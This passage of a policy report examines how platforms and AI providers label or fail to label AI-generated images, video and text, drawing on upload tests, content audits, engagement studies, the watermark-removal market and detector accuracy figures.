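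On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller test with a wider range of tools. They asked ten generators for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so this produced 17 files. They posted the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from an empty account, waited 24 hours and recorded any label the platform had added. YouTube took only the videos, so there were 59 uploads. The platforms labeled 36 of them, or 61%: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube.

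| Tool | Machine-readable marks in the test files | Uploads labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | C2PA and SynthID | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | C2PA | 6 of 7 |
| CapCut | C2PA | 5 of 7 |
| Adobe Firefly | C2PA | 4 of 7 |
| OpenAI | C2PA; SynthID on the image only | 4 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | Plain metadata | 3 of 4 |
| Meta AI | Plain metadata | 2 of 3 |
| Runway | C2PA and SynthID | 2 of 3 |
| Luma | None | 2 of 7 |
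| Kling | Plain metadata | 1 of 7 |

Excluding Luma, the platforms labeled 34 of 52 uploads (65%), hardly better than with Luma included. Of the 23 misses, 18 involved files that carried a readable mark when the researchers posted them.

The most telling results involve C2PA metadata, which TikTok and YouTube both publicly say they use to detect AI content. TikTok missed 4 of the 11 files with valid C2PA metadata, including both of OpenAI's, and YouTube missed 2 of 5. Instagram labeled all 11 files on the same day, so TikTok's misses weren't due to a limit of the technology.

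The results also offer weak evidence that poor coordination between companies causes many of the lost labels. Each of the four platforms has a parent or sister company with a generator in the test: Meta AI for Instagram, CapCut for TikTok, Grok for X and Gemini for YouTube. Platforms labeled all six uploads made with their own affiliate's generator, but only 30 of the other 53. However, six uploads is a very small sample, and in October 2025 Google and Meta had often failed to label even their own content.

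### Why these tests carry the most weight

Upload tests help explain missing labels better than counts of ordinary posts do, because the tester knows that AI made the file and doesn't have to judge by its appearance. Most of the files also still have their marks, which the platform can read without a classifier, so classifier errors can't explain a missing label on those files. The tester doesn't declare the content as AI-made, so any label must come from the platform's own checks.

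The cost of detection is therefore a weak explanation for platforms' failure to label marked files. Reading standard metadata is routine software work, and at least one large platform did it for every C2PA file in a test. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded from the first Indicator audit that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". That is a reasonable reading, but the tests don't show why. A platform might be protecting its revenue, or its engineers might have had more urgent work while no law required disclosure.

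Small upload tests can mislead in other ways. In the September test, a single file changed a platform's score by six percentage points, or by more than twelve on YouTube. All the files came from one prompt and were uploaded from one account on one day. A platform might treat an empty account differently from an established one, or add a label after the 24 hours ended. The rates are therefore weak evidence about whether TikTok is better than X. The evidence that platforms miss readable marks is much stronger, because two separate teams found this in three tests over eleven months.

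The tests also measured platforms under favorable conditions, because the testers uploaded files straight from the generator. Many real posts have already passed through an editing app or another social network.

### What happens to the marks after upload

Most of the original marks were gone when Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts, though YouTube left C2PA data in some files. They could check only what each platform let them save, which was everything on TikTok, only videos on Instagram and only images on X. For YouTube, they used the download option in the creator's own account.

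Few of the test files carried a mark sturdy enough to survive the platforms' processing. Of the 17 files, four had a SynthID watermark when they left the generator, 11 had only metadata, and two had no machine-readable mark.

Social media platforms have long deleted metadata, partly to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy, and they delete it from genuine photographs too. In many of these cases the platform had evidently used the mark before removing it, since it labeled the post. The platform's own viewers saw that label, but except on TikTok, the platform usually passed on the file without the mark.

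The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommended that labels stay with content when people reshare it, so these platforms are falling short of official advice but not breaking a binding rule. The researchers could examine only what a user can download, so they couldn't tell whether a platform removed the mark at upload or at download, or whether it keeps a copy of the original metadata on its servers.

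This makes the first platform to receive a file especially important to regulators, because it may be the last one that can easily identify the file.

### Counting labels on ordinary posts

Other auditors have collected posts from real users and tried to work out which ones AI made. In June 2025, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research group AI Forensics, examined the top 30 search results on TikTok and Instagram for hashtags such as #health, #history and #trump in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people judged each post separately, without seeing whether it had a label.

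About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-made imagery. Of these posts, 58% had no label or other disclosure on 16 June and 41% had none on 26 June. The method was the same on both dates and the searches were nearly the same, so the 17-point drop shows how much such figures depend on what is popular that week. On Instagram, the researchers found only 13 AI-made posts, three of which had labels.

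Creators had added almost all of the labels in the sample. TikTok itself had added only one, although it had told EU regulators that it labeled more than four million AI videos in a year. Both figures can be true on a platform of that size. On TikTok, 53% of videos made entirely with AI carried a disclosure, compared with only 17% of videos that mixed AI and real footage, even though the mixed videos are arguably more confusing for viewers.

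In *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), AI Forensics then followed 354 TikTok accounts that post AI content in bulk. Their posts drew billions of views during the month-long study in August and September 2025. Of about 25,000 posts analyzed in the project's full report, *Agentic AI Accounts*, 55% had no label. Creators had used TikTok's label on 30% and mentioned AI in the description of another 12%. TikTok had added its own label to 1.4%.

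Only 10% of creators disclosed AI in every post, and 30% never did. The rest were inconsistent, and a few removed an AI hashtag for a day and then put it back. Most creators knew about the label, since they used it some of the time, so the missing disclosures seem to reflect a lack of enforcement more than a lack of awareness.

These figures describe heavy users of AI, and the researchers chose the accounts partly by training a TikTok feed to show more AI content. They also counted every post from these accounts as AI-made without checking each one. TikTok required labels only on realistic content, so some of the unlabeled cartoons and animals in the sample may have complied with its rules.

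Labels were even less common on false or misleading posts. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* covers samples from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, which professional fact-checkers reviewed in October 2025. Only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation carried a visible label. Health was the most common subject, and some videos impersonated real doctors. People who post such material have a reason to hide its origin, so one would expect a lower rate here than among AI posts in general.

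Small audits by AI Forensics also found most AI-made posts unlabeled, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues. The audits include two 2026 reports on the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025 and the French elections of 2026.

Their own count is the most recent and the most closely tied to the law. At the end of August 2026, they collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Most came from searches for 15 words linked to the risks that very large platforms must reduce under the Digital Services Act, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician". The rest came from searches for five terms about AI, such as "deepfake".

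The researchers drew 500 posts at random, an equal number from each platform, and at least two people judged each one. They used the European Commission's definition of a deepfake and judged each clip as someone with little digital experience would after watching it once at normal speed. They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them from the risk-related searches. Only 14 of those 43, or 33%, had a platform label. Across the whole sample, the deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

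With only 43 deepfakes in the sample, the true rate for posts like these could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%, by a standard calculation. The sample is too small to rank the four platforms, and the searches don't represent everything on them.

The researchers may also have missed some deepfakes. Five posts in which they saw no clear sign of AI had a platform's AI label, so the platform probably had information they lacked. The fakes they missed are likely to be the most convincing ones. It is unknown whether platforms label those more or less often than obvious fakes, so the 33% could be too high or too low, a problem that an upload test doesn't have.

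Posts from the AI-related searches were labeled much more often. People who add "madewithai" to a caption probably have little to hide and may also tick the disclosure box or leave the metadata intact, whereas someone passing off a fake explosion as news has reason to skip the box and strip the metadata. The study couldn't determine how much disclosure and metadata each contributed, because the platforms reveal too little about where each label came from.

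Platforms sometimes act on a deepfake without labeling it. Within a few weeks, four of the deepfakes had disappeared, three from TikTok and one from Instagram, and X had age-restricted four sexual ones. An audit that counts only labels misses these measures, as well as any fakes that the platforms removed before the audit began.

### What has improved

Platforms now do more of the labeling themselves. In the 2025 audits, creators had added nearly all the labels on TikTok. By August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that creators had added 37% of the labels on TikTok and 42% on Instagram. All four platforms in that study, including X, offered a label for creators and also added some labels automatically. As recently as January 2026, a UK parliamentary briefing reported that X had no specific labeling measures apart from Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts.

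Labels have also become easier to see. In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues found that Instagram's website showed no AI labels, even on posts that had one in the app. The website showed them by August 2026.

YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and the share of its videos with an AI label rose sharply for uploads from July onward. A growing supply of AI videos could explain part of that rise. According to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*, a label does not reduce a video's recommendations or advertising income. Creators can remove a label based only on the internal system, but not one based on more reliable signals, such as C2PA metadata.

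Providers have also changed their practices. Indicator noted in March 2026 that Google was applying C2PA metadata more consistently than in October, and that every platform except Instagram had raised its score. In its August census, Indicator found that some companies publicly committed to watermarking only after the California and EU laws took effect. This is modest evidence that a legal deadline changes behavior even before anyone has paid a fine. However, YouTube has not described its new system as a response to the law.

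### Why the rates don't form a trend

The headline figures from the upload tests rose steadily from 33% in October 2025 to 61% in September 2026, but they aren't directly comparable because the tests covered different platforms and generators. Indicator included LinkedIn and Pinterest, its two best performers in March. The September test left both out and added X, which was its worst performer. Indicator's March test used three generators, while the September test used ten, including Luma, which provided no machine-readable mark for the platforms to detect.

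Audit results are hard to compare. Instagram's score, for example, rose from 14% in March to 82% in September. Some of that increase is probably real, because IPTC reported in March that Instagram did not seem to read C2PA, and by September it was labeling every C2PA file. Part of the increase may also come from counting, because testers might disagree on whether a label that appears only in a post's description counts.

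The figures for ordinary posts are even less comparable with each other, since one audit counted AI hashtags as disclosure and another counted only platform labels. They also can't be compared with the results of upload tests. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labeled 61% of test files and 33% of risky deepfakes, but this does not show that they got worse, because the deepfakes came from other users, who may have stripped the marks or used tools that never added any.

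These percentages do not measure lawbreaking either, and Rijsbosch and colleagues say they did not set out to assess compliance. An unlabeled post can be legal because the EU's AI Act does not bind the platform that carries it or a private person who posts it, and California's duties for platforms have not yet taken effect.

Even a platform's own rules may not cover a given post. Instagram requires creators to label realistic video and audio but not still images, so an unlabeled AI photograph can comply with both the law and the platform's terms. If a platform ignores its own rule, the Digital Services Act gives EU regulators a firmer basis for action. They would still need to show a pattern of neglect, which would mean examining far more posts than any of these audits did. Proving that detectors are missing in California requires no such sampling, and the duty to provide them was already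 in force.

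## What firms and creators gain by leaving labels off

A label hurts a creator only if viewers react differently once they know AI made the post. Researchers have looked for that reaction on TikTok, on a crowdfunding site, in advertising and in many online experiments. Most studies found a loss, but its size varied greatly, and several found none.

### What a label costs a creator

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared audience responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI content. The data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, Science Says' summary for marketers. Posts with a disclosure received 7 to 8% fewer likes, and combined engagement fell by 7%.

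Creators choose which posts to disclose, so the TikTok data alone can't prove that the label caused the drop. But the researchers also found that disclosure reduced engagement in eight preregistered experiments. Viewers felt 14.5% less connected to creators who used AI and thought those creators had put in 15.6% less effort. In the published version, Carney et al. attribute the loss to this weaker connection and rule out doubts about quality or a general dislike of AI as the cause. The effect disappeared when people thought the AI tool took effort to use.

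In *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) found much larger losses in two online experiments, with 325 and 371 participants. Participants viewed Instagram profiles with pictures labeled human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. According to Sørensen's Copenhagen Business School article, *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, emotional engagement with emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, was about 46 percentage points lower with the AI-generated label than with the human-created one, and 24 points lower with the AI-enhanced label. For factual posts, the losses were 27 and 13 points.

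People in an experiment see little besides the post and its label, while TikTok users may scroll past a label without noticing it. Seeger and colleagues also compared AI labels with a "human-created" label, which ordinary posts don't carry. The TikTok figure of about 7% is therefore a better guide for a creator deciding whether to tick the disclosure box.

The loss can be larger when people are spending money. Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, began requiring creators to disclose AI use in August 2023. Wang and Liang (2026) estimate in *How to Disclose?* that the policy cut the funds raised by AI-related projects by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%, relative to other projects. If backers were turning against AI for other reasons at the time, the policy accounts for only part of that drop. Detailed, credible disclosures reduced the losses, while very enthusiastic ones increased them.

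Advertisers face a similar problem, since they may gain clicks by using AI but lose them by disclosing it. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes a study of human-made, AI-modified and fully AI-generated ads, with human experts making the first group. In the study's field test, disclosing AI involvement cut the click-through rate by about 31.5%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The Technical University of Munich describes another study in which AI-made ads that consumers took for human work drew more clicks than human-made ads.

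*The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 760 participants in which ambiguous labels made people avoid content more than clear labels or no label did. China's "may be AI-made" label is ambiguous in this way, so a creator who declares AI use can end up with a label that may put off more people than a clear one would.

### Studies that found no loss

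*Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) tested ten label designs on 911 participants. In a review of this research in *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) notes that the labels convinced people that AI was involved but did not significantly change reported engagement. In a study of only 105 participants, *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that adding detail to a label made no difference to engagement either.

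The research firm MediaScience showed 900 Americans a video ad with one of four AI labels or none. TV Technology's *Study* reports no significant difference in brand choice, ad liking or perceived quality, though a text label shown throughout the ad raised awareness of AI use by 36%. MediaScience has an interest in reassuring advertisers because it developed an AI video platform, which collaborated on the study.

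A label can also help at one stage of a sale and hurt at the next. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales site, some of whom saw a summary of a car's strengths and weaknesses. Adding an "AI-Generated" label to that summary raised requests for a dealer appointment from 1,752 to 2,164, but purchases fell from 70 to 38. The researchers think buyers found the labeled summary more credible, including its account of the car's faults. We can infer little from this about labels on photographs or videos, which viewers don't usually consult for a balanced verdict.

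Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in who seems to be behind the post. If viewers react to a label because they feel less connected to the creator, a test that uses strangers' posts gives them little connection to lose. An influencer who shares personal moments should lose more than an account known for AI-made cat videos. Familiarity may matter too. In a large field experiment, *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* found that the negative effects of disclosing a realistic virtual influencer reversed among people who had dealt with virtual influencers before. Labels could therefore hurt creators less as audiences get used to AI.

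Creators act on the losses they expect from labeling, whether or not those losses would happen. LeeYouk interviewed a creator who makes finance content for an Instagram magazine and had used AI to extend images to fit the layout. The creator hadn't disclosed these edits, considered them minor, and feared that viewers would assume AI had made the entire post and scroll past. LeeYouk interviewed only two creators at that stage of the study, so this example illustrates the motive but doesn't show how common it is.

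### What evaders gain when others label

Labels can also affect how people judge unlabeled posts. If viewers expect AI content to be labeled, they may assume an unlabeled picture is real. The reward for evading the rule would then grow as more people obey it.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested how AI labels affect whether people believe images. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, six with AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked them to rate whether the event shown had really happened. One group saw no labels, while the other two saw labels on three of the six AI images. On a scale from 0 to 1, an "AI-generated" label lowered an image's rating by about 0.09. Seeing labels on some images raised the ratings of unlabeled ones by 0.019.

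That small gain went mainly to the real photographs, whose ratings rose by 0.024. Unlabeled AI images gained 0.011, too little to distinguish from chance. Someone posting a fake therefore benefits almost entirely from avoiding the label, and very little from labels on other people's images.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU true and false claims illustrated with human-made or AI-made images. When labels were present, participants became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with labeled AI images. They seemed to use the labels to judge whether the claims were true. This helps a propagandist who puts a false caption on an old photograph, and it hurts a charity that illustrates a true story with a labeled AI image.

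Avoiding a label had a modest direct benefit in this experiment. Participants correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% of the time when it wasn't. Leaving off the label would let a faker fool about 18 people in 100 instead of 15, which could still matter for a post with a million views.

### Selling output without a visible label

According to OCPL, ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, has three different policies on visible labels for its AI video services. Dreamina, a Chinese image and video generator, puts a visible watermark on free users' output but not on premium subscribers'. Dramart, a service for short AI dramas, directs users to a watermark-free option and explains the legal requirements that come with it. The overseas service Seedance 2.0 omits the visible watermark by default, and ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the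 Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* lists watermark-free downloads among the service's selling points.

Dreamina's premium option can be legal under Article 9 of China's Measures, which exempts only the visible label. ByteDance would break the rules if it also removed the metadata, but OCPL's account of the paid option doesn't suggest that it does.

According to OCPL, Seedance's overseas version doesn't have to follow the Chinese rules. The EU and California don't require providers to put a visible label on every file, though California requires large providers to let users add one. A missing visible label on a Seedance clip is therefore not evidence of a violation in either place, but a missing machine-readable mark could be. Chinese users can reach the overseas version through a VPN, but if they post its clips in China, they have to declare them as AI-generated.

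How much providers earn by charging to remove labels is speculative, as OCPL acknowledges. Some customers may want to hide their use of AI, but others may just not want a logo across a client's advertisement. Charging for removal also gives Dreamina a reason to keep labeling its free videos, since users would be less likely to subscribe if those videos had no label.

The market for removal tools is clearer evidence of demand for evasion. OCPL found free tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and paid services on the shopping site Taobao. Some AI companies offer removal services that can erase their own visible labels, though this may be an oversight. People who use these tools to get around the labeling rules don't have the legal cover that Article 9 gives a Dreamina subscriber.

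Viewers can't see hidden marks, so firms have other reasons to leave them out. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026), which deals with AI-written text, argues that a watermark can reduce quality and use extra computing power, and that customers may switch to a competitor that doesn't use one. A mark can also link a harmful fake to the tool that made it, and *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that providers have little motive to create such evidence. It proposes using watermarks mainly to monitor how much synthetic content is circulating, which might lower providers' resistance.

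Neither paper measures how many customers a provider would lose. Most of the large developers in the 2025 audit of image generators were marking their output before the EU required it, so fear of losing customers can't have been decisive for them. It may matter more to small apps, which have less reputation to protect.

### Why platforms delete metadata

The audits found that platforms remove most marks from the files they process, but you can't tell why from the files alone. At least four reasons are possible, and more than one could apply to the same platform.

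Saving space is a weak reason for a platform to delete a single file's record of origin, because the record is tiny compared with a video. Privacy is a better reason. A phone may record where its owner took a photograph, and a platform that published this could reveal someone's home address. But protecting privacy doesn't require deleting the whole record, since a platform could remove the location and keep the statement that AI made the image.

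Old software probably causes some of the loss. Platforms usually convert uploads into new files of a standard size and format, and a conversion program that predates C2PA won't copy C2PA metadata unless someone updates the program. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention lack of support for C2PA as a cause of lost metadata. YouTube left C2PA data in some files, so the problem can be fixed. A platform that has known about the loss for years without updating its software has at least decided that other work matters more.

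The remaining explanation is commercial. Labels that put viewers off can reduce a platform's revenue, and competition strengthens the motive to leave them off. ChinaTalk argues that no Chinese platform wants to be the strictest enforcer while its rivals let content circulate freely. OCPL also suggests that platforms whose revenue depends on traffic may tolerate more synthetic content.

The audits contain no direct evidence that any platform deletes metadata to hide AI content, and genuine photographs lose their metadata too. Stronger evidence of intent would be a platform that kept camera data but deleted AI records, or internal messages about revenue lost because of labels.

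The evidence that platforms are acting deliberately is somewhat stronger for the design of labels. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers behind the Instagram experiments, told Sørensen that many platforms deliberately make their labels easy to overlook, which lets them meet transparency requirements while users are unlikely to notice the labels. He cites Meta figures showing that about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. However, Wessel is interpreting the platforms' motives from outside, and people can read a label without clicking on it. YouTube, by contrast, announced more prominent labels in May 2026.

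### Firms that benefit from labels

Some companies have commercial reasons to identify AI content. Rednote, a Chinese social media platform, depends on users believing that they are talking to other people, and according to OCPL, it arguably polices AI well beyond what the state demands. From January to April 2026, Rednote handled more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct. Over 800,000 involved accounts that AI ran automatically, and nearly 150,000 involved AI-generated fake posts.

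Most of these cases concern automated accounts, so the figures are weaker evidence about labeling than their size suggests. Rednote restricts the distribution of unlabeled AI posts and can ban repeat offenders, yet OCPL still found many unlabeled AI videos there in June. The company seems to work hardest to stop the AI use that most threatens its business.

Visible watermarks also advertise the tool that made a clip, so a popular video with a generator's logo in the corner can bring in customers for free. Firms get no such advertising from hidden marks or from labels that name no product. Advertisers pay to reach people, so they have reason to ask whether a platform's popular accounts are automated. AI developers want to identify synthetic material because training a model on too much AI output can make it worse. Both groups could use marks that viewers never see, so they have more reason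 to want reliable metadata and hidden watermarks than prominent labels.

An honest advertiser may also benefit from explaining how it used AI. Le (2026) found that consumers judged AI-generated ads more favorably when they thought the ad was clear about AI's role. This supports making disclosures clear, but it doesn't show that disclosing works better for advertisers than staying silent.

### Where the gain outweighs the risk

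The best explanation for why professional creators leave labels off is that they earn more without them. Suppose a creator earns €30,000 a year from posts and labeling reduces that income by 7%, in line with the fall in engagement on TikTok. Labeling then costs the creator €2,100 a year. If the platform's only penalty is a one-year suspension, the creator does better by labeling only when the yearly risk of suspension exceeds 7%. Few creators who skip the label face a risk near that, so even a modest loss of engagement can discourage disclosure.

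People who use AI videos to impersonate doctors or invent news events have an even stronger motive to leave labels off, because a label would defeat the video's purpose. They may already risk punishment for fraud, and a labeling fine adds little to that. Hobbyists who earn nothing from their posts gain a few more likes, but forgetfulness or confusion about the rules may explain their missing labels just as well.

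Platforms have a weaker commercial reason than creators to leave labels off. A viewer who scrolls past a labeled video usually watches the next one, so the creator loses a view while the platform may lose almost nothing. Platforms would lose much only if labels reduced the time people spend on the site or the amount advertisers pay, and the engagement studies measured neither. Commercial interest could explain why a platform makes its labels discreet or gives detection a low priority, but not why TikTok labeled some files that carried C2PA metadata and missed others on the same day.

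What providers gain explains why they leave off visible labels much better than why they leave off hidden marks. Customers will pay for pictures without visible labels, and the law often allows firms to sell them. A small app that omits a hidden mark saves only some engineering work and computing power, but even that can be enough if nobody checks. A large company that doesn't offer the public detector California requires avoids paying to build a tool that could link its generator to harmful fakes. Nobody has measured what that is worth to the company, so it is unclear whether a fine of $5,000 a day would outweigh it.

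## What it costs to detect unlabeled AI content

How often labeling violations are caught depends partly on how hard they are to detect. A regulator can find out in days whether a provider marks its output, or whether a platform labels files that carry a mark. Finding unmarked AI-made posts among everything people upload is much harder. It requires classifiers, and even a small error rate produces many mistakes across millions of posts.

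### Checking marks with known files

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a platform labels marked files. To estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 385

test files. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.5 × 0.5 covers the least favorable case, in which the platform labels half the files. The answer is practically the same for a platform with a million posts a day as for one with a hundred million. If making, posting and checking a file takes five minutes, the whole test takes about 32 hours of work. A sample of the same size would show how often a provider adds standard metadata to its output.

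The files need to come from different generators and accounts and use different formats, because 385 near-copies of one image would reveal little more than a single upload. A regulator that only wants to prove a platform misses some marks needs far fewer files. If the platform misses 30% of marked files, the chance that it labels all 20 varied uploads is below 0.1%.

Measuring how often ordinary users' AI posts lack a label takes a lot of work. If AI made 2% of posts, a random sample would need about 19,000 posts to include 385 made by AI. Someone would also have to judge whether AI made each post in the sample, without knowing the right answer.

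### How well text detectors work

Classifiers do best on long passages of text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four classifiers on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, novels and reviews, and on matching passages from four AI models. The best one, Pangram, wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of the AI ones. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%. A free, open-source detector wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

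These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance. Each detector gives a text a score, and the researchers chose the cutoff for calling it AI-made to suit the same passages they were testing. Results were also worse on passages under 50 words, the length of many social media posts. GPTZero missed up to 20% of the AI-written reviews of that length, and OriginalityAI gave no score for some short passages.

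Raising a detector's cutoff for labeling text as AI means it wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas suggest setting a tolerable false positive rate first, then comparing how much AI text each detector catches. When they capped that rate at 0.5%, only Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the same three commercial detectors on newer AI models in mid-2026. The detectors missed at most 1% of AI text written from a simple prompt. When the AI imitated a particular author's style, they missed 10 to 18%, and in scientific writing 24 to 29%. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human-written passages, while OriginalityAI flagged 4%, mostly fiction.

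The choice of detector therefore matters a great deal. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a test in which some detectors got every human text right and others got every one wrong. The Authors Guild, a writers' organization, warns that an author can lose a publishing contract over a false positive. Some writers told the Guild that they had changed their style to avoid sounding like AI. OCPL describes similar complaints from users in China whose posts were flagged even though they had written them themselves from popular templates. Digital artists there have started livestreaming their work to prove that a human made it.

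### Real photographs and small edits

Image detectors make more mistakes. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), a study for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested five commercial tools on 15 real photographs related to the US–Iran war. The tools wrongly called a photograph AI-made in 10 of 75 verdicts, or 13%. ScamAI got six of the 15 wrong, while Hive and Sightengine made no errors. With only 15 photographs, even a tool that made no errors could have an actual false positive rate of up to about 18%.

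The detector with fewer false positives missed more fakes. The auditors also used AI to change the meaning of each photograph, for example by adding smoke to a nuclear site. Sightengine recognized only five of these 15 fakes. AI or Not, which had wrongly flagged one real photograph, recognized all of them.

The tools differed most on photographs that the auditors had only retouched with AI, flagging between 27% and 93% of them. The tools' makers have no common definition of an AI-made image. A regulator would have to apply the legal definition, and the EU exempts routine editing. A tool could therefore be right to flag a retouched photograph without showing whether anyone broke the law.

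False positives can also help people deny real evidence. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to counter rumors that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Social media users then cited Hive's estimate of a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-made as proof that he was dead. Other images of the café confirmed that the video was real. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit that blurred the background caused the error.

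Fakes that alter only part of a photograph are especially hard to catch. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) found that detectors did well when AI had changed more than half of an image and poorly when it had changed less than a fifth. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) found that two commercial detectors fell from over 90% accuracy on ordinary AI-edited images to about 55%, little better than guessing, on images where only part of the picture came from AI.

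*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 AI-edited photographs with their originals. In 17 of the 20 cases, most of the 24 detectors tested classified both versions as real. One edited photograph, from which AI had removed two parked vehicles, had served as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the detectors distinguished it from the original.

### Generators the detector wasn't trained on

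A classifier learns from examples, so it can fail on images from a generator whose output wasn't in its training data. *SciFigDetect* (2026) reports on a detector trained to recognize scientific figures from one of Google's image generators. It caught 97.6% of that generator's figures but only 28.4% of figures from an OpenAI model.

*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 existing detectors on an equal mix of real images and images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. Most were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. Retraining on a sample of images from the same 26 generators helped a lot, and the best detector, which the researchers had designed, reached 88.5% accuracy. But its accuracy fell to about 70% on two other collections, which included images from generators missing from its training. Developers therefore have to keep retraining their detectors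 as new generators appear.

The decline also shows up in images that people share online. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six detection systems on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-made and half real pictures with misleading captions. One detector caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. The six systems wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of the real pictures. Some of these apparent errors may be sorting mistakes, because software sorted the images using users' notes, and manual checks agreed with it about nine times in ten.

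Yu and colleagues hand-checked the labels on a collection of 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many in support of false claims, and 638 real photographs. At least three quarters of the detectors passed 37% of the AI images as real. The most accurate system, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. It relied partly on material around the picture, such as a caption or a visible watermark. On 126 AI images that came with such material, it caught 78% before the researchers cropped the material away and 60% afterwards.

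Chatbots do badly on video too. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) found in *AI Fools Itself* that three leading chatbots failed to recognize clips without watermarks from OpenAI's video generator Sora in 78 to 95% of prompts. They did better when the clips still had their watermark. Chatbots aren't built to be detectors, but Chrysidis and colleagues found that X users cite chatbots' verdicts as evidence.

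Some newer research is more encouraging. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) describes a detector that scored 93 out of 100 on images from 14 generators newer than its developers' reference collection. The score measures how often the software ranks a random AI image above a random real one, with 50 meaning chance. A platform can't tell from this score how many real photographs the software would flag at a given cutoff.

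### Nine million posts a day

Even a low error rate in testing can produce many errors on a large platform. According to OCPL, the Chinese platform Rednote receives more than 9 million posts a day. Suppose that AI made 10% of them, and that a classifier catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Each day it would correctly flag 810,000 AI posts and wrongly flag 81,000 human ones, so about 91% of its flags would be right.

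If AI made only 2% of the posts, the same classifier would correctly flag 162,000 and wrongly flag 88,200, so only 65% of its flags would be right. The share is lower because there are fewer AI posts to find and slightly more human posts to flag by mistake, while the classifier's error rates stay the same. The last two rows of the table use the error rates of the best system in Yu and colleagues' test, rounded to 60% and 1.6%.

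| AI-made share of posts | AI posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Correct flags a day | Wrong flags a day | Share of flags that are right | AI posts missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 810,000 | 81,000 | 91% | 90,000 |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 162,000 | 88,200 | 65% | 18,000 |
| 10% | 60% | 1.6% | 540,000 | 129,600 | 81% | 360,000 |
| 2% | 60% | 1.6% | 108,000 | 141,120 | 43% | 72,000 |

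In the last row, most of the people the platform flags have done nothing wrong. Real posts may be easier or harder to judge than that collection, which included many fakes good enough to attract fact-checkers. Either way, the rarer AI content is, the more likely a flag is to be wrong.

Pangram made no errors on Epoch AI's 495 human-written passages, but it could still wrongly flag about 0.6% of human writing. At that rate, checking 9 million human posts a day would produce 54,000 wrong flags daily.

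Running detection software costs less than having people review what it flags. Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's price for a short passage at $0.0016, so checking 9 million short texts a day would cost about $14,400 a day, or some $5 million a year. A large platform can afford that, though images and video may cost more. In the first row of the table, the classifier produces 891,000 flags a day. At one minute per flag, reviewing them would take about 1,860 people working eight hours a day.

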